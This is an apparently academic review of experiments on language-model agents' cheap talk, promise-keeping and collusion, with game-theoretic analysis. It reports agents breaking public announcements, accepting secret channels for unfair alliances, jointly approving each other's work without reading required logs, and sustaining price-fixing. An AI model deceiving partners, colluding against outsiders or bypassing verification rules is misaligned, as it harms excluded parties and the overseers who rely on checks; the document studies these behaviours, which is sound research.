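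Training can reinforce a joint deviation only if the agents try it together. Suppose all three normally choose A, and each independently tries B in 1 per cent of rounds. A particular pair tries B together in about one round in 10,000. An agent that tries B is nearly always switching alone, so its average reward is about 4.1 for B and 5.9 for A. It learns to avoid B, although it would get 8 if a partner switched too. The agents would probably keep choosing A, even though all-A isn't coalition-proof.

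A private channel makes the discovery easier because a learner can keep separate estimates for rounds in which a particular symbol has passed between it and its partner. If two agents choose at random after a new symbol, while agent 3 stays at A, B yields each of them 6 on average and A yields 4. Both learn to choose B after the symbol and A otherwise, without needing a concept of a deal or a word for one. However, a neural network that has learned to choose A might also choose it after the new symbol, and the pair would then take much longer to find the deviation.

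The outcome also depends on where learning starts. If all three agents begin by choosing at random, B yields 5.75 on average and A only 2.5, so self-interested learners would tend to move towards B from the start. They would then end up all choosing B and getting 3 each, without ever having had an agreement to break.

On a public channel, agent 3 can also learn what the symbol predicts, but only from experience. Suppose it estimates 6 for A and 4 for B, with a learning rate of 0.05. Each time the pair switches and agent 3 stays at A, it gets 0 and its estimate for A falls by 5 per cent. That estimate drops below 4 only after the eighth loss. The audience view assumes that agent 3 understands the first announcement it reads. If agent 3 has stopped learning, it may never respond, and the pair's deviation remains profitable even though its messages are public.

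How the designer assigns reward changes what the agents learn from the same deviation:

| Who shares a reward | Reward at all-A | If one agent switches to B | If a pair switches to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 each | 4 for that agent | 8 for each of the pair |
| Only the pair | 12 for the pair | 6 for the pair | 16 for the pair |
| All three | 18 for the group | 8 for the group | 16 for the group |

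Separate rewards reinforce the pair's deviation once the two agents have found it. A reward shared only by the pair also reinforces it and may help them find it, since the agents that Cao and colleagues trained on shared reward were the ones that learned to talk. Two agents could share a reward in this way if one company trains them and another company trains the third.

A reward shared by all three discourages the deviation, but it doesn't guarantee all-A. With two agents on B, the group gets 16, and a switch by any one agent lowers this to 8 or 9. Agents that reach this arrangement early in training could get stuck there, because both agents on B would have to switch together to reach all-A. Shared reward also doesn't protect people outside the group, such as the customers of two firms that cut their output.

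Self-play trains an agent against copies of itself, usually earlier versions, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists negotiation among its uses for language models. Its effect on joint deviations depends on whose reward the agent learns from. If the designer averages the reward over all three positions, a policy that makes private deals gets 16/3, or about 5.3, which is less than the 6 it would get by keeping to A. If only the newest version learns, from its own position, it gets 8 when an older copy accepts its offer and 4 when the copy stays at A, so whether it learns to make such offers depends on how often older copies accept. Later versions would also be in the third position, and might learn to choose B before anyone makes an offer.

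## Do language-model agents keep their word and believe each other?

Developers train language models on human text, in which people often make and keep promises, and then train them further. On the training view, the models may keep and believe promises out of habit, even when the payoffs give them no reason to. On the interest view, promises should hold in a game like Weakest Link, where nobody gains by misleading the others, but not in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 partly support each view, but few clearly distinguish between them.

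### Messages and steadier play

The largest experiment is in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, by Nunzio Lorè, Hongan Zhu and Babak Heydari. They used four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and paired each model with a copy of itself. Each of 19,200 pairs played ten rounds of one of four games, choosing A or B in each round without knowing when the game would end. In half of the pairs, the agents sent each other one short sentence before each choice.

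Averaged over all models, games and framings, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations and increased it in five, all of which presented the game as a friendship or as teamwork.

A steady agent is not necessarily honest, since one that promises to cooperate in every round and always defects never switches its action. Lorè and colleagues do not report how often the agents' actions matched their words. They also told the agents not to disclose their intended action, so the messages were not promises in the strict sense. An agent could write that it hoped for mutual benefit but was not supposed to write "I will choose A".

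Qwen and Granite account for most of the drop. Without messages, they switched 94 and 92 per cent of the time, respectively. Messages lowered those rates by 83 and 74 percentage points, compared with 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon.

Strategy doesn't explain why Qwen and Granite alternated so much. In the Harmony game, A is the better choice whatever the partner does, yet without messages both models chose it only about half the time. The table shows the share of choices that were A, first without messages and then with them. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, A is the cooperative action.

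| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 44% → 91% | 48% → 92% | 50% → 94% |
| Granite | 48% → 76% | 57% → 86% | 53% → 85% |
| Gemma | 72% → 82% | 91% → 92% | 93% → 94% |
| Falcon | 70% → 80% | 87% → 86% | 86% → 86% |

Messages made Qwen choose A 44 percentage points more often in both the stag hunt and Harmony. Trust can't explain the increase in Harmony, where an agent doesn't need to trust its partner, and it may not explain much of the increase in the stag hunt either. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that a tendency to avoid repeating the last letter would produce the same alternation, but they didn't test for this by swapping the labels or the order of the options.

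Gemma and Falcon are probably a better guide to what messages do. Their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose by about 10 points, and their behaviour in the stag hunt barely changed.

Across all four models, both agents cooperated in 72 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds with messages and 42 per cent without. In a single round, a promise to cooperate is not self-committing, and most people in Charness's one-round version broke theirs. But these agents met repeatedly and didn't know which round would be the last, so an agent that defected risked losing its partner's cooperation later. Cooperation can be an equilibrium under those conditions, so the result doesn't contradict the interest view.

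The stag hunt in this experiment contains Aumann's incentive to mislead, because an agent that plays safe gets 3 if its partner cooperates and only 1 if not. However, mutual cooperation gives each agent 5, and cooperating is at least as good as playing safe once the partner is 1/3 likely to cooperate, compared with 7/8 in Aumann's example. Gemma and Falcon already cooperated about 90 per cent of the time without messages, so promises had little room to increase cooperation.

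### The content of a message and the presence of text

Any text placed before a choice can change what a language model does. So to find out whether the content of messages mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed 38,400 decisions from games with messages. They kept the earlier history fixed, changed only the text just before the choice, and recorded the probability the model gave to A.

If this probability is $p_t$ in one round and $p_{t+1}$ in the next, the chance that two independent choices differ is

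$$p_t(1-p_{t+1}) + (1-p_t)\,p_{t+1}.$$

An agent that is 90 per cent likely to choose A in each of two rounds has an 18 per cent chance of switching between them. The chance is 50 per cent if the agent is undecided in both rounds, and 82 per cent if its probability of choosing A falls from 90 to 10 per cent. A message can therefore make an agent less likely to switch by making it more certain or by keeping its preference from changing.

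The next table gives the change in expected switching, in percentage points, compared with no text. Negative numbers mean steadier play. The irrelevant text was a few facts such as "The sky is blue".

| Text before the choice | Qwen | Granite | Gemma | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's real message | −12.9 | +0.8 | +0.4 | −4.4 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | −13.1 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −5.4 |
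| Irrelevant facts | −7.4 | −2.4 | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| Irrelevant facts, shown as the partner's message | +8.2 | +10.9 | +6.4 | +0.5 |

Irrelevant facts gave Qwen more than half the benefit of a real message and gave Falcon all of it, so part of the effect comes from text of any kind. But when Lorè and colleagues presented the same facts as the partner's message, all four models became less steady, which shows that the models do distinguish a partner's message from other text.

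Messages cut Granite's switching by 74 points over whole games, but its latest message had almost no effect. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the reduction comes from earlier messages, the agent's own words or the accumulated history.

Another replay comes closer to testing belief. The researchers set the partner's last action to A or B, then showed the agent either a cooperative message, in which the partner said it would pursue mutual benefit, or a selfish one, in which it said it would put its own score first. After A, the selfish message made play less steady than the cooperative one did, by 3 points for Qwen and as much as 40 for Falcon. After B, the cooperative message made play less steady, by between 1 and 24 points. The agents evidently interpreted the messages in light of what the partner had just done, though a measure of steadiness can't show which messages they believed.

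To find the part of the network involved, Lorè and colleagues also removed the component that separates cooperative from selfish messages in one late layer of Qwen. Switching in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 6 to 70 per cent. They didn't remove a random component for comparison, so other damage to that layer might have had a similar effect.

### Promises that name an action

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) introduced the stag hunt that El Mir and colleagues later used, in which agents could say in one word what they would do. With four different models as players, cooperation was 0 per cent without messages and 96.7 per cent with the one-word broadcast. When the players were two pairs from the same model families, cooperation rose from 52.2 per cent without messages to 100 per cent with them.

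"Stag" made up 73 per cent of the messages in cooperative rounds. Some agents tried "together" or "cooperate", which worked less well, Madmoun and Lahlou think, because these words don't name an action.

Both views predict this success because hunting hare always yields 3, so Aumann's objection hardly applies. Hunting stag is also worthwhile if there is at least a 30 per cent chance that all three others will do the same.

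Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game is a harder test. Four agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot and divide it equally, and agents can then pay to punish each other. If the multiplier is 1.6, an agent gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, so a promise to contribute isn't self-committing unless the threat of punishment supports it. If the multiplier is 4, the agent gets the whole token back.

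| Multiplier | Contributions, no messages | Contributions, with messages | Average payoff, no messages | Average payoff, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% | 71% | 184 | 128 |
| 4 | 55% | 100% | 458 | 480 |

With the lower multiplier, messages raised contributions but lowered the agents' earnings. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Three OpenAI models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, also went from no cooperation to full cooperation when they could communicate. However, Madmoun and Lahlou tested these models only with the multiplier of 4, where an agent lost nothing by cooperating. The payoffs in that version are hard to interpret, because full contributions over ten rounds should have earned each agent 800 tokens, not 480.

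### When one agent lies

El Mir and colleagues then replaced one agent in the stag hunt with a short program that broadcast "stag" in every round but always hunted hare, so the group could no longer succeed. The table gives the share of the remaining agents that chose stag.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
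| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One liar that hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Nearly all the agents believed the first broadcast, and the payoffs gave them no reason to doubt it. Judging a message by its sender's interests does not protect agents from a sender that lies without a motive.

From the second round on, the agents could see all earlier messages and actions. Choosing stag was now certain to yield 0, while hare still yielded 3, yet on average more than a third of the choices were stag. After the first betrayal, Mixtral chose hare for the rest of the game in 13 of 13 trials and DeepSeek in 19 of 19, but Llama did so in only 3 of 13 and Qwen in 2 of 15. The average payoff per round was 2.42 for Mixtral and DeepSeek and only 0.45 for Llama and Qwen.

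In one transcript, Qwen had failed four times in a row and still chose stag, on the grounds that the repeated cooperative words might indicate growing trust. The training view would predict this of an agent that has learned to heed cooperative language. But Mixtral and DeepSeek also learned from human text, and they stopped heeding such language at once. The training view is compatible with both responses and doesn't predict which model will show which. El Mir and colleagues can't identify the cause of the difference either, because the models differ in size, training and much else.

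The split varies with group size as well as with the model. GPT-4o gave up on stag in all 27 trials across two sets of four-player games, but in only 10 of 27 trials with five or six players. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model in the study, gave up in all 17 trials with four players and 8 of 14 with six. In 12 of its 27 four-player trials, GPT-4o had chosen hare before anyone betrayed it. In one of these, it reasoned that the different capitalisation of "stag" in the others' messages might signal uncertainty.

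When a liar hunted hare only half the time, more of its victims kept hunting with it. The liar earned 2.64 per round and the others earned 2.37. Occasional successes kept them all in the hunt, although any agent could have earned 3 per round by always choosing hare.

### Telling agents what they cannot see

The same researchers' result on visibility, introduced in the first section, shows that agents can lose trust even when none of them lies. Cooperation in the ring collapsed when the prompts disclosed that agents could read only their neighbours' messages, but not when the prompts left this out.

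The two prompts differed in more than whether they disclosed the limit. The silent prompt also left out the number of players and hid unseen players' past actions as well as their words. The prompt that disclosed the limit asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and added "Is it safe to cooperate?", which gave agents a reason to hesitate.

Comparisons within each version avoid most of these problems. When the prompts described what agents could see, all four agents chose stag in 70 per cent of rounds with full broadcast and 5 per cent in the ring. When the prompts did not mention visibility, all four chose stag in every round under both arrangements. Missing messages therefore did no harm by themselves, and a prompt about visibility did limited harm when no messages were missing. Cooperation collapsed only when the two were combined. Nobody has yet tested whether plainly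 stating the limit on what agents can see, without the question about safety, would have the same effect.

The payoffs alone don't justify the collapse. Each agent in the ring reads messages from two of the other three. If it trusts those two completely, it needs only a 30 per cent chance that the third will hunt stag to do the same, and the third has the same incentives as everyone else. But if each agent expects the others to worry about what they can't see, hare becomes the right choice for all of them. In the disclosed ring, where agents knew that messages were missing, Mixtral and DeepSeek chose stag in only 7 and 8 per cent of cases, compared with 67 and 59 per cent for Llama and Qwen. Mixtral and DeepSeek were also the models that stopped cooperating after a betrayal.

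El Mir and colleagues argue that liars and limited visibility make each other's effects worse. Their results only partly support this. In a star, where the outer agents read only the central agent's messages, honest agents chose stag 13 per cent of the time when the liar was at the centre and 28 per cent when it was at the edge. Without a liar, agents in the disclosed star chose stag 24 per cent of the time, so a liar at the edge made no clear difference.

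### Frontier models and broken announcements

Two studies from 2026 tested more capable models. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, a series of one-round games with three to five players. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its action. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 29 to 68 per cent.

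This figure overstates how unreliable the models are, because the models didn't choose the announcements and the researchers went through every possible combination, including many in which keeping one's word helps nobody. In the volunteer's dilemma, for instance, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1 as long as somebody volunteers. If two players announce that they will volunteer, one of them can back out and gain 1 without hurting anyone.

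Models broke their announcements 73 per cent of the time when doing so could benefit them without harming the group, and 38 per cent of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. Pure payoff maximisers would have broken them in both cases. The comparison mixes different games, but it suggests some restraint.

GPT-5.1 rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and found little or no awareness of breaking a promise in most of it. Shi and colleagues infer that the models optimise payoffs without reflection more often than they deceive deliberately. But the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", so a model could have noticed the inconsistency without mentioning it.

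In the other study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played ten rounds of the same six kinds of game, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action after reading everyone's announcements.

Two of the games test the interest view well. In the diner's dilemma, five people split a bill equally. The expensive dish gives 10 points of enjoyment and costs 8, while the cheap dish gives 5 and costs 2. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to its share of the bill, so each diner does better ordering it, whatever the others order. But everyone nets 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one. A promise to order the cheap dish is therefore not self-committing.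 In Weakest Link, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent does best by matching the others' effort. An agent that plans to do little gains nothing if the others do more, so it has no reason to mislead them.

GPT-5.2 behaved largely as the interest view predicts. It broke 15.3 per cent of its announcements in Weakest Link and 96.7 per cent in the diner's dilemma, where it kept announcing that it would order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one. Its agents also rated each other as untrustworthy throughout that game, so their announcements came close to babbling. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in Weakest Link. In the diner's dilemma, it broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second.

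In diner's dilemma groups that mixed Claude and GPT, the agents became more honest without cooperating more. All of them ordered the expensive meal in every round. At first, about 90 per cent said they would order the cheap one, but by the fourth round they all announced the expensive one. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, while each agent's payoff stayed at 2.

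Llama doesn't fit either view. When Llama agents played the diner's dilemma only with each other, they broke 98.4 per cent of their announcements by saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 on average, almost the maximum for the group. Nobody was worse off because of these broken announcements, so the rate of broken promises is a poor measure of harm.

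In the cases where agents broke their word most often, they had privately planned more than 90 per cent of the breaches. By contrast, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5 per cent of its breaches in the volunteer's dilemma. Some of the planned breaches may have been deliberate deception, but Shi and colleagues asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would say in public, which may itself have suggested that the answers could differ. They caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action.

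None of these experiments changes only the safe player's payoff in a stag hunt, as Clark and colleagues did with people, so Aumann's objection remains untested on language models, including the most capable ones.

### Trust between different models

Shi and colleagues also placed a single Llama agent among four GPT agents or four Claude agents in the diner's dilemma. The Llama agent earned 0.82 per round with the GPT agents, who earned 2.37, and 0.02 with the Claude agents, who earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, although every agent could see who had broken their word.

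They explain this by saying that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. But belief alone can't explain what Llama did, because an agent that fully believes the others will order cheap still gains 3.8 by ordering expensive. Llama must also have tended to cooperate when it expected the others to.

The payoffs suggest roughly how often Llama ordered cheap. If the other four players always ordered expensive, Llama would get 2 by doing the same and −1.8 by ordering cheap. Its average earnings then imply that it ordered cheap in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT and 52 per cent with Claude, and the others' earnings imply the same shares. When it played only with other Llama agents, it ordered cheap almost every time, even though nearly all the announcements it read said expensive. Its losses may therefore come as much from a habit of ordering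 cheap as from misplaced trust, and teaching it to doubt announcements might not remove them.

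## Do messages hold a joint deviation together?

The claim that agents collude can mean that they propose a joint deviation, carry it out, or punish a member that backs out. Only the punishment is enforcement, so a transcript full of proposals is not evidence of enforcement.

Some joint deviations need no enforcement. In the three-agent game, when a pair has switched to B, neither member gains by going back to A alone. Two firms that agree on a high price do need enforcement, because each gains at first by undercutting the other.

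### From a proposal to an alliance

A proposal has no effect if the other agent refuses it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language-model agents a secret channel to one partner of their choice and told them that the channel was unfair to the other players. It opened only if the chosen partner also agreed. Ten of the 12 models accepted every offer of the channel, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every one. Only 30 per cent of GPT-4.1's acceptances and 23 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's led to an alliance, because both models mostly invited Claude.

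Claude's refusal depended on the wording. When the offer still described a private channel but no longer called it unfair, Claude accepted every time and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 58 per cent of the time.

Zeng and Rudzicz studied what alliances do once they exist by having four smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, play a card game called Liar's Bar. Four players take turns putting one to three cards face down and claiming that all those cards match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge faces a higher risk of elimination.

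Partners with a secret channel exchanged 1,869 messages over 31 games. They agreed not to challenge each other in 73.7 per cent of the messages and told each other what cards they held in 79.6 per cent. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6 to 30.7 per cent, while they bluffed slightly more often. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game.

The partners seem to have acted on their pacts, but the pacts may not explain the whole change. At a full table, at most one partner sits directly after the other and can challenge it. If the partners had stopped challenging each other but challenged outsiders as often as before, their combined challenge rate should have fallen by about half, to 49 per cent. It fell further, which suggests that they also challenged outsiders less, unless much of the play took place after other players had dropped out.

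Partners also challenged each other less without messages, when Zeng and Rudzicz replaced the channel with a secret hint. The hint told both partners to let each other's bluffs pass and to challenge the other players. But the channel made total scores more unequal than the hint did. On a scale where 1 means that all four players have equal total scores, the final value was 0.74 without any secret tool, 0.69 with the hint and 0.60 with the channel. One likely reason is that partners could use the channel to tell each other their current cards, which a standard hint can't reveal.

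Sharing cards also made betrayal easier. A partner that knows the other's hand can tell when the other is bluffing and challenge the bluff without risk. The partners' low challenge rate suggests they rarely did this, but doesn't show how a betrayed partner would have responded.

### When words and actions disagree

In Liar's Bar, what the partners said roughly matched what they did. Nakamura and colleagues found a much looser connection in cooperative tasks. To measure collusion in actions, they first calculate each agent's regret, which is the most it could have added to its own payoff by changing only its own choice:

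$$\delta_i(a) = \max_{a_i'} u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a).$$

The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. A positive value means that, on average, members came closer to their individual best than non-members did. In the three-agent game, with agents 1 and 2 as the coalition, the coalition advantage is as follows.

| Outcome | Average regret of agents 1 and 2 | Regret of agent 3 | Coalition advantage |
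|---|---|---|---|
| All choose A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents 1 and 2 choose B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Only agent 1 chooses B | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| All choose B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The measure correctly identifies the pair's move to B, but it is also positive when agent 2 doesn't follow agent 1, even though both then earn less than they did at all-A. A positive value therefore doesn't prove that a coalition gained anything.

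In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in a larger group a secret channel and compared the results with those from a single public channel. Some pairs had only their normal cooperative instructions, while others were told to maximise their joint reward. GPT-5.4 then scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change after adding the secret channel | Normal instructions | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
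|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Conversation score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Nakamura and colleagues describe a rise in advantage without suspicious talk as hidden collusion. But the count for normal instructions is weak evidence of it. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of the 19 models would show a rise about 32 per cent of the time. At least 15 would do so only about 1 per cent of the time, so the effect of the instructions is much clearer.

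The conversations under normal instructions also look fairly innocent. In one, an agent claims a high-priority task that suits its skills and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. An agent explicitly told to favour the pair instead proposes that they keep nudging the others towards the heavy work. A second channel also gives two agents more room to coordinate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy.

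The paper also found the opposite mismatch, "collusion on paper", in which agents plan to collude but often choose harmless actions. Across the 19 models, the change in the conversation score correlated weakly and negatively with the change in coalition advantage (−0.24 under normal instructions and −0.14 when the prompt favoured the pair). With so few models, these figures are compatible with no relationship, but they give no reason to think that the most suspicious conversations are the most effective.

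Sometimes the members of a coalition lack the power to carry out their plan. In a simulated hospital system, Nakamura and colleagues told coalitions to raise their own reward without lowering the total. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources had an average normalised regret of 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.20 to 0.32 for coalitions of ordinary departments.

Partners can also interfere with each other. In a task where agents divided up software tickets, coalition members sometimes claimed authority or offered favours to influence the rest of the group. In the worst cases, these tactics raised the coalition's regret to more than 2.6 times its level without persuasion, because both members went for the same attractive ticket.

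### Approving each other's work without a deal

Agents can also break a rule together without any of them proposing it. *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduced a game in which two agents repeatedly do separate tasks and check each other's work. An agent may accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log of how the partner did it. The log is far too long for the message limit, so an agent that follows the rule can only reject the work.

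Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE* that agents in the original study began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6 per cent of runs, across ten models. The game pays 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was actually correct. If an agent's work is correct with probability $p$, its partner expects $10p$ from accepting it unread and $10(1-p)$ from rejecting it. The model Luo and colleagues tested was right about 87 per cent of the time, so accepting its work was worth 8.7 points on average, and rejecting it, as the rule required, was worth 1.3.

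Each agent earns more by breaking the rule whatever the other agent does, so neither needs a promise from the other. Measured by reward, following the rule isn't a Nash equilibrium. The same incentive can lead two agents separately to approve each other's work unread, even though they may look like a coalition. The harm to the people who rely on the checks is the same whether or not the agents coordinate, since about 13 per cent of the approved work is wrong.

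Luo and colleagues examined public transcripts from 100 Qwen3.6 agents and found that 98 had written a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. When an agent that was still rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted at its next verdict 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 11.4 per cent after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 97.2 per cent and zero.

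Some pairs do make a deal. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs from three models play a version of the game until they had accepted each other's work twice, and saved 45 such histories. Nine of them began with an explicit agreement in the chat. In one, a Gemini agent proposed that both accept if their conclusions seemed reasonable, since neither could send a full log. GPT-6-Luna agents came to accept each other's work without any explicit agreement.

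Cahyono then restarted the saved histories after removing the reward, the agents' memory or a partner. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unread work.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stopped without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stopped, private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
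| Reward stopped, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stopped, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never accepted each other's work. The reward therefore started the behaviour, but the agents' memory kept it going. After the notice, Gemini pairs continued in every episode if they had begun with an agreement and in 96 per cent of episodes if they had not. DeepSeek pairs always continued, with or without an agreement. Pairs without an agreement continued so often that an agreement could make the behaviour almost no more durable.

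After the chat was deleted, Gemini pairs that had begun with an explicit agreement still accepted unread work in 96 per cent of episodes, while the other Gemini pairs did so in only 22 per cent. Cahyono suggests that agents with an agreement had repeated it elsewhere, for example in the reasons they gave for their verdicts. GPT-6-Luna, which had made no agreements, stopped accepting unread work entirely when its chat was deleted. Old messages can apparently sustain a joint deviation without containing a deal, perhaps because they record earlier occasions when a summary was good enough.

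Replacing one partner is a better test of whether the agents were keeping a bargain. With the reward off, Cahyono wiped one agent's memory and left the other's intact. The new partner rejected every time. The experienced agent still accepted unread work in 73 per cent of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. An agent trading approvals should have stopped once its partner stopped approving. Gemini's rate did fall a long way from 100 per cent, but it may have been retaliating, or the new partner may have reminded it of the rule.

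The messages in those games did not persuade the new partner to join in. But new partners started accepting when the reward continued, and pairs with one experienced agent usually returned to mutual approval sooner than pairs of new agents. When Cahyono brought in a new agent from a different model, mutual approval also returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

The agents also showed no particular loyalty. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted errors in one agent's work, experienced partners read the log and rejected the faulty work in 133 of 135 cases. They had come to believe that a summary was enough evidence, but dropped that belief once they could read the log.

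If incentives produce the deviation, better incentives in training should remove it. A penalty for accepting bad work is a fragile fix. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, an incorrect one costs 1, and accepting incorrect work costs a further $\lambda$. Accepting unread work still has the higher expected reward if

$$2p > (1-p)(2+\lambda).$$

At $p = 0.87$, rejecting is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds about 11, and this threshold is higher for more capable agents. Luo and colleagues instead trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward that depended on the evidence. Accepting without the log always scored −1, rejecting without it scored 0, and a correct verdict based on the full log scored 1.

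After training, both agents accepted unread work in 1 per cent of episodes, down from 65 per cent. The agents still had the same channel, memory and misleading feedback after each verdict. A trained agent also kept rejecting when its partner was an untrained agent that accepted. This is good evidence for the training view, at least for a deviation that each agent would make alone.

### Forcing one member to cheat

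In the approval game, neither agent can gain by double-crossing the other. In price-fixing, a firm can gain by undercutting, and stable high prices don't show that anyone would punish it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment by copying a running market, including each agent's history and the random numbers that would shape its next answers. In the copy, they forced one agent to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period. They then ran both versions and compared the other agent's prices.

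Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63. If the rival also charges 1.63 in the next period, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. A response doesn't have to be a punishment, because a firm that cares only about its current profit also lowers its price somewhat when its rival does. In this market, such a firm's response would be between 0.29 and 0.44. Tran and Yu call a response enforcement only if it is stronger than that and the cut is unprofitable.

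They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, to set prices for one of two firms that could not send messages. The training opponent was the agent itself, a program that copied the agent's last price, or a program that often cheated. Afterwards they paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run of each kind. "Competitive profit" is the profit in the one-period Nash equilibrium. The last column gives the total discounted change in the cheating firm's profit over nine periods, in units of one period's competitive profit.

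| Training opponent | Profit relative to competitive profit | Rival's response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Program that copies the last price | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Program that cheats | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Agents trained against themselves learned to always charge their cost plus 0.50 and ignore the other firm. Their training partner never cut its price systematically, so they had no reason to connect their own price with their rival's. The forced cut lost money only because prices were already close to the competitive level.

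Against the copying program, a price cut won customers for one period, and then the opponent lowered its price too. The agent learned to keep its price high. It never learned to respond to a cut, because this opponent never cut first. When two agents trained this way meet, each could profit by undercutting the other, but neither does. They act as if a cut would be punished, although neither agent would punish one.

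The cheating program charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in about half of the periods. An expensive price war would have stopped it from cheating for ten periods. The agent instead learned to copy the program's last price, which was less expensive. This was profitable immediately, because the program soon returned to the monopoly price. When the agent played against a copy of itself, the same habit worked as a punishment. Their profits were almost identical to those of the pair that punished nothing, so nobody could have distinguished the two pairs by market results alone.

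This enforcement was unreliable and weak. Tran and Yu repeated the training with nine random seeds. Seven of the resulting pairs held their prices well above the competitive level, but a 10 per cent price cut lost money in only four of them, and the loss was small in two of those four. The copies in the other two pairs fell into a price war.

A matched cut is also a mild punishment. At the prices where the pairs settled, a 10 per cent cut gains 0.395 at once, and having it copied costs 0.434 in the next period. If the two firms keep passing the lower price back and forth, these gains and losses alternate. With $\gamma$ as the value today of one unit of profit next period, the cut loses money only if

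$$0.395 < 0.434\,\gamma, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma > 0.91.$$

Smaller cuts are safer for the agent that cheats. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them in full, while cuts of 20 per cent were unprofitable.

The agents never learned to punish cheating with a price war, although it would have earned them more than matching. In each run they tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the agent on the result, it learned to start price wars in all four runs, but in three of them it did so mostly in situations like those it had practised in. Training can therefore teach a punishment that agents don't learn on their own, but the punishment may not carry over to a new partner at a different price.

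### Enforcement when agents can talk

Tran and Yu tested messages in a different market, where traders privately learn what an asset is worth and then place orders. Aggressive trading moves the price against everyone who trades in the same direction, so traders can earn more if they all hold back. The agents were copies of Qwen3-8B with no special training, and each could send one message per period. They proposed acting together 79 to 84 per cent of the time. None threatened to punish a trader that stopped holding back, and when Tran and Yu forced one agent to make such a threat, the others did not respond.

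Qwen3-8B traders can punish. When a prompt told them to hold back and to answer aggressive trading with aggressive trading, they did, and the test detected it. A channel alone didn't lead them to agree on such a plan. This is weak evidence that messages can't support enforcement, because traders without special training earned no more than competitive profits even without a channel, so they may never have had a profitable arrangement to protect.

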